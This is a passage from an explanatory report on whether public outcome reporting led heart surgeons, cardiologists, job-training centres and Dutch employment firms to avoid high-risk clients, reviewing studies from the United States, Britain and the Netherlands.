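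If 35% of the sicker patients die without an operation, there will be 3.5 deaths instead of 2 among the ten who lose their place. If the ten healthier patients who replace them would have had a 7% risk of death without surgery, operating on them prevents only 0.1 deaths. In total, 1.4 more of the 1,000 patients die. This raises the death rate of all heart-attack patients by only 0.14 percentage points, while the surgeons' rate falls by one point.

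The example is simpler than what Dranove and colleagues found. In their main comparison, sicker patients did not have noticeably fewer bypass operations, so surgeons' refusals cannot directly explain why those patients did worse. When the researchers compared New York and Pennsylvania only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, they found that the rate of bypass operations fell by about one percentage point among sicker patients and rose by about one point among healthier patients. In that comparison, readmissions with heart failure rose by 1.5 points among the sicker patients.

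Another difficulty with the main result is that the estimated fall in angioplasties is too small to account for all the extra heart failure readmissions, even if every lost angioplasty had led to one. For every 100 sicker patients, the estimates imply 1.5 to 1.7 fewer angioplasties, almost no change in bypass surgery, and 2.1 more people readmitted with heart failure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment of sick patients, that delays did further harm, and that medical practice changed in ways their records did not capture. Nobody observed these changes, which leaves more room for some other cause. Chance may also account for some of the gap, as none of the estimates is exact.

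### How well does the finding hold up?

Many researchers have objected to measuring illness by previous hospital spending, which Shahian and colleagues call "idiosyncratic". The measure is crude. About 70% of the heart-attack patients had no hospital spending in the previous year, so the average depends on the remaining 30%. A patient who had been in hospital with a broken hip would count as sicker than one with badly diseased arteries who had stayed at home, though a surgeon might well rank them the other way round.

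One advantage of the measure, though, is that a surgeon's staff could not make a patient look sicker by recording more risk factors, because hospitals filed those bills before the patient's heart attack or bypass. New York's own predictions could be manipulated in this way. In the survey by Burack and colleagues, 58% of surgeons said that they or an employee reported the data, and 40% said the gaming of risk factors was the part of the system that most needed improvement. This difference between the measures may be why Hannan and colleagues found patients getting sicker while Dranove and colleagues found them getting healthier. The two studies also covered different people, since Hannan's included younger patients and stopped in 1992.

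Patients' ages, which are hard to misrecord, give some support to those who doubt that surgeons avoided high-risk patients. Between 1987 and 1992, the share of New York's elderly bypass patients who were over 80 rose from 7% to 11%, and the share with a recent heart attack rose from 8% to 12%, according to figures from Peterson and colleagues cited by Shahian and colleagues. In 1992, New York's patients had much the same risk factors as those elsewhere in the country. However, bypass patients were getting older across the United States in this period, so New York's share of patients over 80 could still have fallen relative to other states. The data also end only a year after surgeons' names first appeared in a newspaper.

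In 1996, Nowamagbe Omoigui and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital in Ohio, reported that an average of 96 New Yorkers a year had come to them for bypass surgery between 1989 and 1993, up from 61 a year between 1980 and 1988. These patients had a higher predicted risk than those from anywhere else, which suggested that New York's surgeons were sending their highest-risk patients out of state.

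The objections to this study are strong. Shahian and colleagues report that Chassin, the state's health commissioner in the early 1990s, and others pointed out that publication could hardly have changed referrals before 1991, two years into the period the Cleveland researchers treated as the report-card era. The 482 patients who went to Cleveland were only 0.65% of the New Yorkers who had bypass surgery from 1989 to 1993, and their predicted risk hardly changed once the reports appeared. Peterson and colleagues found that the share of elderly New York bypass patients who had surgery in any other state fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992.

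Patients probably did not leave New York for surgery in large numbers. But a patient whom surgeons turn away may have angioplasty, drugs or no treatment instead, and will not appear in any count of people who travelled for surgery. Peterson and colleagues found that elderly New Yorkers became significantly more likely to have a bypass after a heart attack. This is also consistent with the estimate by Dranove and colleagues that report cards increased the total number of operations but that all the extra ones went to healthier patients.

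Glance and colleagues found that riskier patients in New York in the late 1990s tended to have better surgeons, but this pattern may not last. The economics blog Healthcare Economist notes that the best surgeons may have been nearer the end of their careers and less worried about their scores, in which case later generations might behave differently.

The Dranove study covers at most the first four years of the two programmes. This limits its verdict on them more than its finding of selection, because Dranove and colleagues warn that the long-run benefits could be large if poor surgeons leave and others improve. Later data do not suggest that avoidance kept growing. Between 1994 and 1999, the number of New York's Medicare bypass patients aged 80 or over rose by 65% and emergency admissions rose by 26%, according to research by Hannan that Shahian and colleagues summarise. But that research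 begins in the last year of the Dranove study, so it cannot show whether surgeons had already become more selective by then.

Only New York and Pennsylvania published surgeons' results, so anything else that changed there at about the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the report cards. Statistical tests also tend to overstate certainty when so few states adopt a policy. Dranove and colleagues checked whether the two states were already changing differently from the others by allowing them their own trend over time. The shift in bypass surgery and the rise in heart-failure readmissions among sicker patients remained. Both also held in the comparison with neighbouring states, although the increase in spending was no longer statistically significant.

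Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) describes a later paper on Pennsylvania, which found that providers did not select patients while they were receiving report cards that the public could not see. If selection began only when the report cards were published, that would suggest that fear for reputation caused it. But the finding is equally consistent with little selection at any time.

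Shahian and colleagues report that Werner and colleagues compared New York with other states and found that, after report cards appeared, the gap in bypass surgery use widened by 2 percentage points between white and Black patients and by 3.4 points between white and Hispanic patients. One possible explanation is that some surgeons took race or ethnicity as a sign of risks missing from the records. Another is that white patients made better use of the new information. Overall averages of age and illness would not have revealed the change.

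California also released bypass report cards, in 2001, 2003 and 2005. Romano and colleagues found that the average predicted risk of the state's patients stayed stable. But Shahian and colleagues reported that it fell by a quarter at hospitals with unusually high death rates after the results came out. A statewide average can therefore hide a large change at some hospitals. The hospitals with high death rates may have turned sick patients away, or doctors may have referred them elsewhere.

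Shahian and colleagues conclude that the observational evidence that heart surgeons avoided high-risk patients is not compelling, though they accept that statewide figures may miss decisions about individual patients. They find the evidence of avoidance in angioplasty stronger. Their scepticism seems fair for widespread refusal, which would be hard to reconcile with rising numbers of very old and emergency patients. It is less persuasive for occasional refusals, because most New York surgeons who answered an anonymous survey admitted to at least one, and a few hundred refusals a year would make little difference to a state's averages. The claim that report cards seriously harmed sicker patients rests mainly on the Dranove study, so it is less certain.

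### What happened to hospitals and surgeons with poor ratings?

If low-rated hospitals had protected themselves by refusing sick patients, they should have treated fewer of them after a bad report. Cutler and colleagues tested this with New York's clinical records for 1991 to 1999. They compared hospitals' bypass operations before and after the state first publicly identified each hospital as having a significantly high death rate.

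In the following year, these hospitals did about five fewer bypass operations a month, a drop of roughly 10% for a hospital of average size. The entire drop was among patients with a below-average predicted risk. The number of high-risk patients did not change significantly and, if anything, rose slightly. Cream-skimming would produce the opposite pattern. Cutler and colleagues think the most likely reason is that healthier patients and their cardiologists chose other hospitals, although surgeons who mainly did routine operations may also have stopped working.

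The flagged hospitals' risk-adjusted death rate also improved. It had averaged 3.82% before the report, fell by a substantial 1.2 percentage points in the first year and stayed lower for three years. But the state is more likely to flag a hospital after a run of bad luck, and the hospital's death rate will then tend to return towards normal even if its care stays the same. Avoiding patients with unrecorded risks could also have lowered the rate. Cutler and colleagues could not determine which changes inside the hospitals had produced the improvement.

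The researchers detected no gain in patients at hospitals with significantly low death rates. Results from other studies differ on how much ratings affected demand. Cutler and colleagues cite work by Mukamel and Mushlin (1998), who found that New York hospitals and surgeons with better published results gained market share faster. Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*, found no such link over a longer period. In Pennsylvania, Wang and colleagues found that both very ill and less ill patients became less likely to have a low-rated surgeon, but that hospitals' patient volumes did not respond to their ratings.

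Few cardiologists said that the report cards had much influence on their referrals. In Pennsylvania, 87% told Schneider and Epstein that the report card had little or no influence. Brown, Epstein and Schneider surveyed New York's cardiologists in 2011, after the state had been publishing report cards for two decades, for *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (2013). Although 94% knew about the report cards, only 25% said that the cards had a moderate or substantial effect on referrals, according to Shahian and colleagues, and 71% had never discussed them with a patient.

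This indifference was a missed opportunity, because the published results predicted how later patients would fare. Jha and Epstein found that patients who chose a top-performing surgeon or hospital from the latest available report were about half as likely to die as those who chose one from the bottom quarter.

The reports may have had more effect by changing which surgeons operated. According to MDedge, 20% of surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped doing bypass surgery in New York after publication, compared with 5% of the rest. If the remaining surgeons took over their patients, average results would have improved even if no one turned away a sick patient. This could explain some of the long-run fall in New York's death rate.

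But it is uncertain how many left because of their ratings. The surgeons who stopped had a median age of 61, so some were probably close to retirement. Jha and Epstein traced 25 of the 31. Nine had retired, seven had moved to jobs that did not involve treating patients, and nine were still doing bypass surgery outside New York. Of the 18 who answered a question about their decision, ten said the report card had not influenced it.

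## What happened with angioplasty, in Britain, and when the riskiest patients were left out of the count?

In angioplasty, a cardiologist guides a balloon or a small metal tube called a stent through a blood vessel to open a blocked heart artery. Its medical name is percutaneous coronary intervention, or PCI. New York began reporting deaths after angioplasty in the early 1990s, Pennsylvania in 2001 and Massachusetts in 2005.

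In *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*, Zimmet puts the death rate for angioplasty at about 0.6% for planned procedures and more than 40% for patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts cannot pump enough blood to supply the body. One patient in shock therefore adds as many expected deaths to a cardiologist's record as 65 or more planned procedures.

### Did cardiologists avoid the sickest patients?

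*Public reporting and case selection for percutaneous coronary interventions* (Moscucci, Eagle and colleagues, 2005) compared 69,048 angioplasty patients in 34 New York hospitals with 11,374 in eight hospitals in Michigan, which had no public reporting. In New York 0.83% of the patients died in hospital, compared with 1.54% in Michigan. But New York's cardiologists had treated healthier people. Heart attacks accounted for 8.7% of procedures in New York and 14.4% in Michigan, while patients in shock accounted for 0.38% in New York and 2.56% in Michigan. When the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, the difference in deaths disappeared.

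These figures cover only people who had the procedure, so at most part of the gap might arise because New York's cardiologists treated as many sick patients as Michigan's but more healthy ones. Extra healthy patients would have lowered the shares of heart attacks and of shock by about the same proportion, but New York's share of heart attacks was 40% lower than Michigan's and its share of shock was 85% lower. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in how doctors defined shock, and eight hospitals may not represent all of Michigan.

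New York's angioplasty patients were still healthier than Michigan's in 2011 and 2012. *Collaborative quality improvement vs public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention* (2015) compared about 52,000 patients in New York with 53,500 in Michigan over those two years. Among patients with similar recorded risks, the odds of dying in hospital were 28% lower in New York. Public reporting may have improved care there, or the state's cardiologists may have avoided patients with unrecorded risks.

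Many cardiologists said that publication affected their decisions. Craig Narins of the University of Rochester and colleagues sent an anonymous questionnaire to the 186 cardiologists named in New York's latest angioplasty report, and 120 replied, according to HealthDay. In the resulting paper, *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making* (2005), 79% agreed that the published death rates had sometimes influenced whether they performed angioplasty on a patient. That is about half of all the cardiologists in the report, even if none of those who did not reply were influenced. Of those who replied, 83% agreed that patients who might benefit could miss out because of the reports.

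A later survey went to 456 cardiologists in New York and Massachusetts. Almost two thirds of those who answered said they had at least twice avoided an angioplasty the patient needed because they feared it would hurt their published results. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018) adds that a similar number had felt pressure from colleagues to avoid the procedure when it might end badly. As with the surveys of bypass surgeons, these answers show that avoidance happened but not how many patients it affected.

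### Did more heart-attack patients die?

The best test of harm, as in the Dranove study, is what happened to all heart-attack patients, whether or not they had the procedure.

In *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012) used Medicare records to compare New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania with seven nearby states that did not report results. The table gives the share of heart-attack patients who had angioplasty in 2010. An ST-elevation heart attack is a severe type that doctors recognise from the heart's electrical trace.

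| | Reporting states | Non-reporting states |
|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks | 37.7% | 42.7% |
| ST-elevation heart attacks | 61.8% | 68.0% |
| Other heart attacks | 30.3% | 33.7% |
| Patients in shock or cardiac arrest | 41.5% | 46.7% |

After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the differences remained significant for ST-elevation heart attacks and for shock or cardiac arrest, but not for the "other" group.

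Massachusetts began public reporting during the study, so its rates before and after can be compared. The share of heart-attack patients who received angioplasty hardly changed there, going from 40.6% to 41.1%, while it rose from 41.8% to 45.6% in the non-reporting states. Among patients in shock or cardiac arrest, the rate fell slightly in Massachusetts, from 44.2% to 43.9%, and rose from 36.6% to 44.8% in the other states. Public reporting may have kept Massachusetts doctors from expanding treatment as doctors elsewhere did. The other states may also have been catching up, since Massachusetts had been treating more of its sickest patients to begin with.

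Overall, 12.8% of heart-attack patients in the reporting states died within 30 days, against 12.1% elsewhere, which was not a significant difference. But the study could have missed real harm from the lower rate of angioplasty. Even if each missing angioplasty would have cut a patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, a large benefit, five fewer procedures per 100 patients would raise the overall death rate by only half a point. That is smaller than the 0.7-point gap that the study could not distinguish from chance.

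After ST-elevation heart attacks, 13.5% of patients died in the reporting states and 11.0% died elsewhere, according to Medical Xpress' *Rates of procedures such as angioplasty lower in states with public reporting* (2012). But the reporting states did only about six fewer angioplasties per 100 of these patients. The missing procedures could explain the whole gap only if every ten of them would have prevented about four deaths. That is implausibly many, so other differences between the states probably contributed.

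Joynt and colleagues could not tell whether the procedures doctors had avoided were useful or useless. The American College of Cardiology's *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention With Utilization and Outcomes* (2012) points out that bypass surgery increased as angioplasty declined, so some patients may have received a different and possibly more suitable treatment.

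A later study, *Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality* (Waldo, McCabe and colleagues, 2015), did find more deaths. It examined 84,121 heart-attack patients in New York, Massachusetts and six non-reporting states between 2005 and 2011. After adjustment, patients in the two reporting states had 19% lower odds of having angioplasty and 21% higher odds of dying in hospital. Compared with the non-reporting states, the odds of death were 29% lower among patients who had angioplasty but 30% higher among those who did not. Selection could produce some of this difference by moving very sick patients from the treated group to the untreated one. But moving patients between groups can't raise the total number of deaths, so the overall increase is more troubling.

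The two studies differ in ways that might explain their different results. Joynt and colleagues studied only Medicare patients and counted deaths within 30 days. Waldo and colleagues did not restrict their study to Medicare patients, left out Pennsylvania and counted only deaths in hospital. If hospitals in New York and Massachusetts kept patients longer, they would record more deaths in hospital even if no more patients died within a month. Both studies also compared a handful of states that may differ in ways unrelated to public reporting. Together they are good evidence that reporting reduced the use of angioplasty in very sick patients, and weaker evidence that more people died as a result.

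### New York stops counting patients in shock

New York responded to the concern about avoidance by leaving patients in cardiogenic shock out of its published angioplasty death rates, as a trial in 2006 and 2007 and permanently from 2008. If fear of publication had been keeping these patients from treatment, angioplasty for them should then have increased faster in New York than in other states.

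James McCabe of the University of Washington and colleagues tested this using hospital records of 45,977 patients who had a heart attack with shock between 2002 and 2012. They compared New York with California, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey. In New York, the share who had angioplasty rose from 30.5% before the change to 39.7% afterwards, while the share who died in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%, Zimmet reports. After adjustment, the likelihood of angioplasty rose by 28% in New York and 9% in the comparison states, while the risk of death fell by 24% in New York and 9% in the others, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016).

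The improvement in survival looks too large for angioplasty alone to explain. These percentages, applied to New York's starting figures, imply about six more angioplasties and about seven fewer deaths per 100 patients than if New York had followed the trend elsewhere, so each extra procedure would have had to save more than one life. New York's hospitals may have been improving their care of these patients in other ways. Doctors may also have begun to diagnose shock in milder cases, since the diagnosis could now keep a death out of their published results. Those patients would have been more likely to survive, which would make treatment look more effective than it was.

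*Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016) matched 1,063 patients in New York with 1,063 similar patients in Michigan and found a less favourable result. The table shows the share who had angioplasty.

| | 2002–2005 (New York counts shock) | 2006–2007 (trial exclusion) | 2008–2011 (permanent exclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
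| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 10.1 | 12.8 | 17.1 |

The rate rose by almost a third in New York but by even more in Michigan, which had no public reporting. On these figures, the exclusion did not narrow the gap.

The two studies agree closely about New York but disagree about what would have happened there without the exclusion. Angioplasty became 9% more likely in McCabe's four comparison states, while the rate rose by 40% in Bangalore's Michigan sample. Bangalore's study is much smaller, so chance could have affected it more, but comparisons with New Jersey and California gave largely similar results. The exclusion probably helped some patients get treatment, though how many is uncertain. Both studies found that New York continued to treat fewer patients in shock than the comparison states.

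A further exclusion had no visible effect. In 2010, New York stopped counting selected patients who were in a coma after a cardiac arrest. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) covers 26,379 people who had a heart attack and cardiac arrest between 2003 and 2013. Before the change, patients in New York were 21% less likely to have angioplasty than those in comparison states. Afterwards they were 18% less likely, which was not a significant improvement, and the trend in deaths did not clearly differ either. The exclusion applied to only some of the patients in the study, so the study could have missed a small benefit to that group.

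### Who decides which patients qualify?

An exclusion protects a cardiologist only if the patient clearly meets its terms. Sripal Bangalore, who practises in New York, said in Healio's *Rates of invasive treatment for cardiogenic shock lag in NY* (2016) that the state's definition of shock was strict and that doctors had to prove a patient met it before starting the procedure. Bangalore thought this was a more likely reason for the remaining avoidance than lingering stigma. If a cardiologist suspects shock but can't yet prove it, the patient's death could still count in the cardiologist's results, and gathering the proof may delay urgent treatment.

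The rule also appears to have changed which tests patients had. One way to document shock is right heart catheterization, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the right side of the heart. Zimmet notes that its use was declining among heart-attack patients in general but rose significantly among those in shock after the exclusion began. Some of these tests may have guided treatment, but the timing suggests that doctors ordered others to get patients excluded.

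A looser definition would reassure more doctors, but it would also make it easier to exempt patients merely because they seemed likely to die. The treating doctor and hospital supply much of the evidence, so the state would have to check their records. Three cardiologists, Kirtane, Nallamothu and Moses, accepted in an editorial that strict criteria were necessary to prevent gaming, but argued that the exclusion might not go far enough. Cardiovascular Business' *Public reporting of PCI may dissuade physicians from treating high-risk patients* quotes their suggestion that deaths may be the wrong measure of angioplasty.

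Some patients will narrowly miss qualifying for any exemption. By the time of a study covering 2009 to 2013, New York exempted patients with refractory shock, meaning shock that does not respond to treatment, but still counted patients with other shock. Those patients were now among the most likely to worsen a cardiologist's score.

The same study recalculated the scores with all patients in shock included, and then with all of them excluded. The results stayed close to the existing scores, with a correlation of 0.99 for physicians and 0.92 for hospitals, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But 10% to 15% of the physicians rated unusually good or bad under one exclusion rule were not unusual under the other, according to Healio's *PCI mortality rates unaffected by inclusion of patients with cardiogenic shock* (2017). For a cardiologist near the threshold, the definition of shock could determine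 whether the state published a damaging rating. The high correlations suggest that many others had less to fear from these patients than they believed, although the scores could include only patients whom doctors had agreed to treat.

Leaving patients out has a drawback too, because the public can no longer see how well doctors treat them. In an editorial on that study, Frederic Resnic and Arjun Majithia proposed that the authorities keep collecting and reviewing every case but leave extremely high-risk emergencies out of the published reports.

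New York has since moved in this direction. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician-level reports*, the state dropped all emergency angioplasties from physicians' published results, but not from hospitals', starting with the report covering 2018 to 2021. Emergency cases include patients who had a heart attack or cardiac arrest in the 24 hours before the procedure and those with non-refractory shock. A recent heart attack is probably easier to verify than the severity of shock, so there should be fewer disputes about who qualifies. Research cited in *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* found that deaths after angioplasty rarely result directly from a complication of the procedure and mostly reflect how ill the patients were, so the change loses less information about doctors' skill than it might seem to. The studies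 of the earlier exclusions end by 2013, so they can't show whether this broader one has made doctors less likely to avoid high-risk patients.

### Britain names its surgeons

Britain began publishing surgeons' results after a scandal over high death rates in children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The public inquiry's 2001 report called for releasing the results of individual consultants, the senior doctors responsible for patients' care.

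The surgeons' professional society began cautiously, with a 2003 report that named every consultant heart surgeon but gave no exact death rates for bypass surgery, only whether each surgeon met the society's standard. The standard was to fall within the 99.99% confidence interval around the national average, which was so wide that an average surgeon would have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling outside it by luck. The Guardian newspaper then used freedom-of-information law to obtain and publish surgeons' death rates. Some were raw and others were adjusted by different methods, which Waterworth and colleagues thought encouraged meaningless comparisons. Exworthy, Gabe and colleagues report in *Professional autonomy and surveillance* (2019) that participation was voluntary at first but has been compulsory across ten medical specialties since 2013.

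Surgeons in the Manchester study turned down about one in 11 referred patients as too high-risk, but it is hard to tell whether publication made them more selective. Waterworth and colleagues had hoped to compare the figures with those from before surgeons expected publication, but the hospital had no computerised records for that period. After two years, 58% of the patients turned down were still alive, compared with 94.5% of those who had surgery, though the refused patients were sicker to begin with.

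In a 2019 survey of trainee heart and chest surgeons, 93% of respondents thought that publishing outcomes had probably or definitely led to risk-averse behaviour (Ganeshan and Baburi, 2021, *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons’ Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery*). However, only 44 of the 257 trainees replied, and those with strong objections may have been the most likely to do so. The trainees were also mostly describing what consultants did, not their own decisions.

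In follow-up interviews, one trainee said that a surgeon does not want to be the only one in a unit accepting high-risk cases, because colleagues may see it as overconfidence. Another described a consultant who would not repair a heart valve if there was even a small risk that the patient would need a second operation, although many of the valves were repairable. A count of refusals would not include this kind of avoidance, because the patient still has surgery. Two trainees thought caution had some benefit because it had stopped some less experienced surgeons from taking on reckless cases.

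Trainees also thought publication had reduced their chances to operate. Deaths in operations performed by a trainee count towards the supervising consultant's record, which gives the consultant a reason to keep difficult cases for themselves. More than three quarters of the respondents said publication had made their training worse. If they are right, some of the harm will fall on future patients, whose surgeons will have had less practice. But one interviewee said they had learned more with a consultant standing opposite, and 45% of respondents agreed that publishing surgeons' results had contributed to better outcomes in British heart surgery.

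Not all senior surgeons felt the same pressure. Exworthy and colleagues studied one English hospital between 2008 and 2010, interviewing five of its surgeons and observing meetings about patients' deaths. They found that surgeons grudgingly accepted the publication of results. One senior surgeon said that it had no effect on his practice and that he never looked at his own figures. The hospital had been among the first in England to publish results online, so its surgeons may have been unusually comfortable with it.

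British cardiologists have dealt with the riskiest angioplasty patients differently from New York. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* (McAllister, Ludman and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that includes patients in shock and adjusts for their higher risk of death. In the 336,433 procedures used to build it, 29.3% of patients in shock died within 30 days, against 1.3% of the others. A cardiologist who accepts a patient in shock is judged against that higher risk and doesn't have to prove that the patient is exempt, although the diagnosis of shock still affects the score.

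The model leaves out people treated for a cardiac arrest outside hospital, partly because the researchers feared that counting them would encourage doctors to avoid them. The researchers identified these patients using ventilation before the procedure as the marker, which is simple to check but imprecise, since patients can need a ventilator for other reasons.

### Why might the British and American findings differ?

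British trainees describe much the same behaviour as American doctors, but their accounts are weaker evidence than the American comparisons of treatment rates. Researchers in the United States could compare states that published results with states that did not. British surgeons all came under the same national system at roughly the same time, after years of expecting it, so there is no obvious comparison group or clear starting date. The clearest American evidence is also about emergency angioplasty, while most of the British accounts are about heart surgery.

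British and American surgeons also face different incentives. The wide range in Britain's original standard gave surgeons less reason to fear a run of bad luck. Most surgeons in the National Health Service earn a salary, so a poor rating threatens their income less directly than that of an American surgeon who depends on referrals. But a salaried surgeon also doesn't lose a fee by refusing a patient.

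Britain is still one of the few countries that publish death rates for named surgeons, according to the review that Leivaditis and colleagues published in August 2026. Among the trainees in the 2019 survey, 89% supported publishing hospital death rates, but only 23% supported publishing surgeons' own. Waterworth and colleagues also proposed reporting results for whole hospitals, and suggested that a surgeon discuss every refusal with at least one colleague. A hospital's figures are less sensitive to a single death because they cover more patients, and they don't attach that death to one surgeon's name. But the hospital would still have a reason to avoid dangerous cases, and its doctors might feel pressure from colleagues to do so, as some American cardiologists did.

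## Does the same thing happen in job training, addiction treatment and schools?

Governments also judge job-training centres, addiction clinics and schools by their results, often with money at stake. Some of these services have turned away or neglected hard cases, but others have not. In one American training centre, caseworkers even preferred the applicants with the worst prospects.

### Job training in the United States

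The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 created a federal programme that offered poor Americans classroom courses, subsidised work at private firms and help with finding a job. More than 600 local centres ran it. They had money for only a small fraction of the people who qualified, so they had to choose. The law required them to serve those who could benefit from training and those who most needed it, who were not necessarily the same people.

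*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) describes how the government scored the centres. It set yearly targets, mainly for the share of trainees in work when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and for the wages of those who had found jobs. A successful centre could receive as much as 20% to 30% on top of its regular budget. It had to spend the money on later trainees and could not pay it to staff as bonuses. The government also supplied a statistical model that states could use to adjust the targets for a centre's clients and local economy, a form of risk adjustment.

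*The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates* (Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond, 1993) compared Tennessee's trainees with people who were eligible for training, to find out whether centres chose the most employable. The table uses figures from their 1992 working paper, *Reality or Illusion*, which covers 9,109 adults who enrolled in 1987 and a survey sample of 1,335 eligible adults.

| | Trainees | Eligible adults |
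|---|---|---|
| Had not finished high school | 36% | 73% |
| Lived in an urban area | 24% | 62% |
| Black | 22% | 34% |
| Received disability support for people on low incomes | 4% | 12% |
| Women | 57% | 58% |

About 71% of the trainees found jobs, and the 1993 paper estimates that about 62% would have done so if the centres had enrolled eligible people at random. But women enrolled in proportion to their numbers even though they were less likely than men to find work after training, and mothers on welfare were slightly over-represented, so the centres were not simply maximising their placement rates.

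Even the nine-point difference probably exaggerates the effect of the centres' choices. According to the working paper, much of the fall would have come from enrolling more people in cities. Since each centre served its own area, no caseworker chose between a city applicant and a rural one. Many eligible people also never applied. Heckman and colleagues note that people with steady, low-paid jobs qualified for the programme but seldom wanted it, and that many of the least educated had never heard of it.

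Selection did seem to occur later in the process, where staff had more influence. In a 1995 study of four centres, Heckman and Smith found that accepted applicants were less likely to enrol if they were Black, poorer, less educated or without recent work. Some of them may have chosen not to enrol.

A study of the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, examined which applicants caseworkers accepted, the decision they controlled most directly. The researchers predicted applicants' earnings over the following 18 months from their characteristics. Caseworkers favoured people with low predicted earnings, although accepting them made the centre's targets harder to meet. Heckman and colleagues attributed this to a preference for helping the needy. The study covers only one centre, but it shows that a caseworker's sense of duty can outweigh a reward that goes to the employer.

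### Did it matter whom the centres chose?

Avoiding high-risk heart surgery patients can lead to deaths because those patients often have the most to gain from surgery, but job training seems to have been different. At 16 of the centres, researchers had randomly assigned accepted applicants to the programme or to a control group that could not join it for 18 months. Heckman and colleagues compared the two groups' earnings at each percentile, for example the 30th percentile of one group with the 30th of the other.

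Among women, the lowest fifth earned nothing over the 18 months with or without training. The gain from training was roughly constant from there up to the 90th percentile and larger in the top tenth. This comparison assumes that training doesn't change the order in which people rank by earnings, which nobody can check. If the assumption is right, a centre that picked more employable people would have raised its placement rate without changing the total effect of training much. Heckman and colleagues concluded that the objection to creaming in this programme had to be about fairness.

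The results for particular groups were less clear, and most of the differences between groups were too uncertain to guide whom the centres should have accepted. Women on welfare, who had poor job prospects, seemed to gain more from training than other women, so avoiding them would have been somewhat wasteful. Men who already had a job when they applied gained more than other men.

A more serious problem was that the scores hardly reflected what training achieved. The researchers divided the people in the experiment into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and work history. They then checked whether the groups that scored higher on the government's short-term measures also had larger gains in earnings and employment, compared with the control group, after 18 and 30 months. The relationship was weak and in many cases negative. In one comparison, the hourly wage on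 leaving the programme explained only about 3% of the variation in earnings gains. The clearest exception was that, for men, having a job 13 weeks after leaving went with larger earnings gains.

One explanation is that good training may lead people into further study, which keeps them out of work for a while but raises their earnings later. Gains for small groups are also hard to estimate, and random error in the estimates would hide part of any real relationship. But most of the five earlier studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed also had mixed or negative results. The study with the most favourable results examined a programme that trained similar people for a single occupation, where further study was less likely.

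### What happened when Dutch firms were paid only for success?

Under the American programme, a centre that missed its targets still had its regular budget. The Netherlands made much more of its providers' income depend on results. Between 2002 and 2005, the Dutch benefits agency hired private firms to help unemployed and disabled people find work. At first it typically paid half the fee unconditionally and half when a client found a job. It then moved a growing share of contracts to full payment by results, under which a firm earned nothing for a client who did not find work.

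Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, studied the change using records of 243,830 clients, whom the agency had assigned to firms in about 8,500 groups. The agency fixed the payment terms before firms bid, and firms did not know which individuals they would receive. Firms could send some clients back after meeting them, but a firm that returned too many risked losing future contracts.

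The study compared changes among client types whose contracts switched to full payment by results with changes among those whose contracts did not. The table gives the switch's estimated effect, in percentage points.

| | Unemployed clients | Disabled clients |
|---|---|---|
| Firm sent the client back | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Client did not start for another reason | −0.1 | +5.5 |
| Client found a job | +2.8 | +1.2 |
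| Client found a job with a contract of 6 to 12 months | +2.3 | +3.3 |
| Client found a job with a contract of more than 12 months | +0.5 | −2.1 |

The new contracts helped more unemployed people find jobs, and there was no sign that firms became more selective. But the extra jobs were mostly short-term, and the study could not show whether they led to lasting work.

The results were worse for disabled people. The overall increase in jobs was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of clients that firms returned rose by 1.4 percentage points, which is large given that firms returned only about 2% of all clients. The share of other clients who never started rose by 5.5 points, but this is harder to interpret because some may have found work on their own. Koning and Heinrich suggest that firms may also have discouraged people from taking part, which the records would show as the client's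 decision.

Selection also increased more in groups of fewer than 50 clients, probably because small groups are riskier for the firm. Suppose each client has a 34% chance of finding a job, about the average in the study. A firm with 100 clients can expect 34 to find jobs, but chance will typically move that number by about five, or 14% of the firm's income from fees. A firm with ten clients can expect 3.4 to find jobs, with a typical variation of 1.5, or 44%. A surgeon who performs few operations may avoid risky patients for the same reason.

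Koning and Heinrich also looked for parking, the neglect of clients a firm has already accepted. They had no record of how much help each person received, so they used an indirect test. If firms were concentrating on their most promising clients, those who found jobs should have found them sooner. Among disabled people under the new contracts, successful clients found work nearly a fifth faster, and changes in the overall placement rate could not explain the difference. The unemployed showed no such effect. Faster job-finding could also mean that firms had become better at their work, but then more disabled people should have found jobs overall.

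The agency used full payment by results mainly for people it thought had good job prospects. The study therefore provides little evidence of what firms would do if they had to bear the whole risk for the people hardest to place.

### Can higher fees for harder groups prevent creaming?

One remedy is to pay more for difficult clients. Britain's Work Programme tried this by dividing claimants into nine groups, based on the benefits they had been receiving, and offering firms different fees for each group. Carter and Whitworth argued that the groups were too broad, because people on the same benefit could have very different chances of finding work. Creaming and parking remained common under these graded fees, which also applied to the provider who described the traffic-light system.

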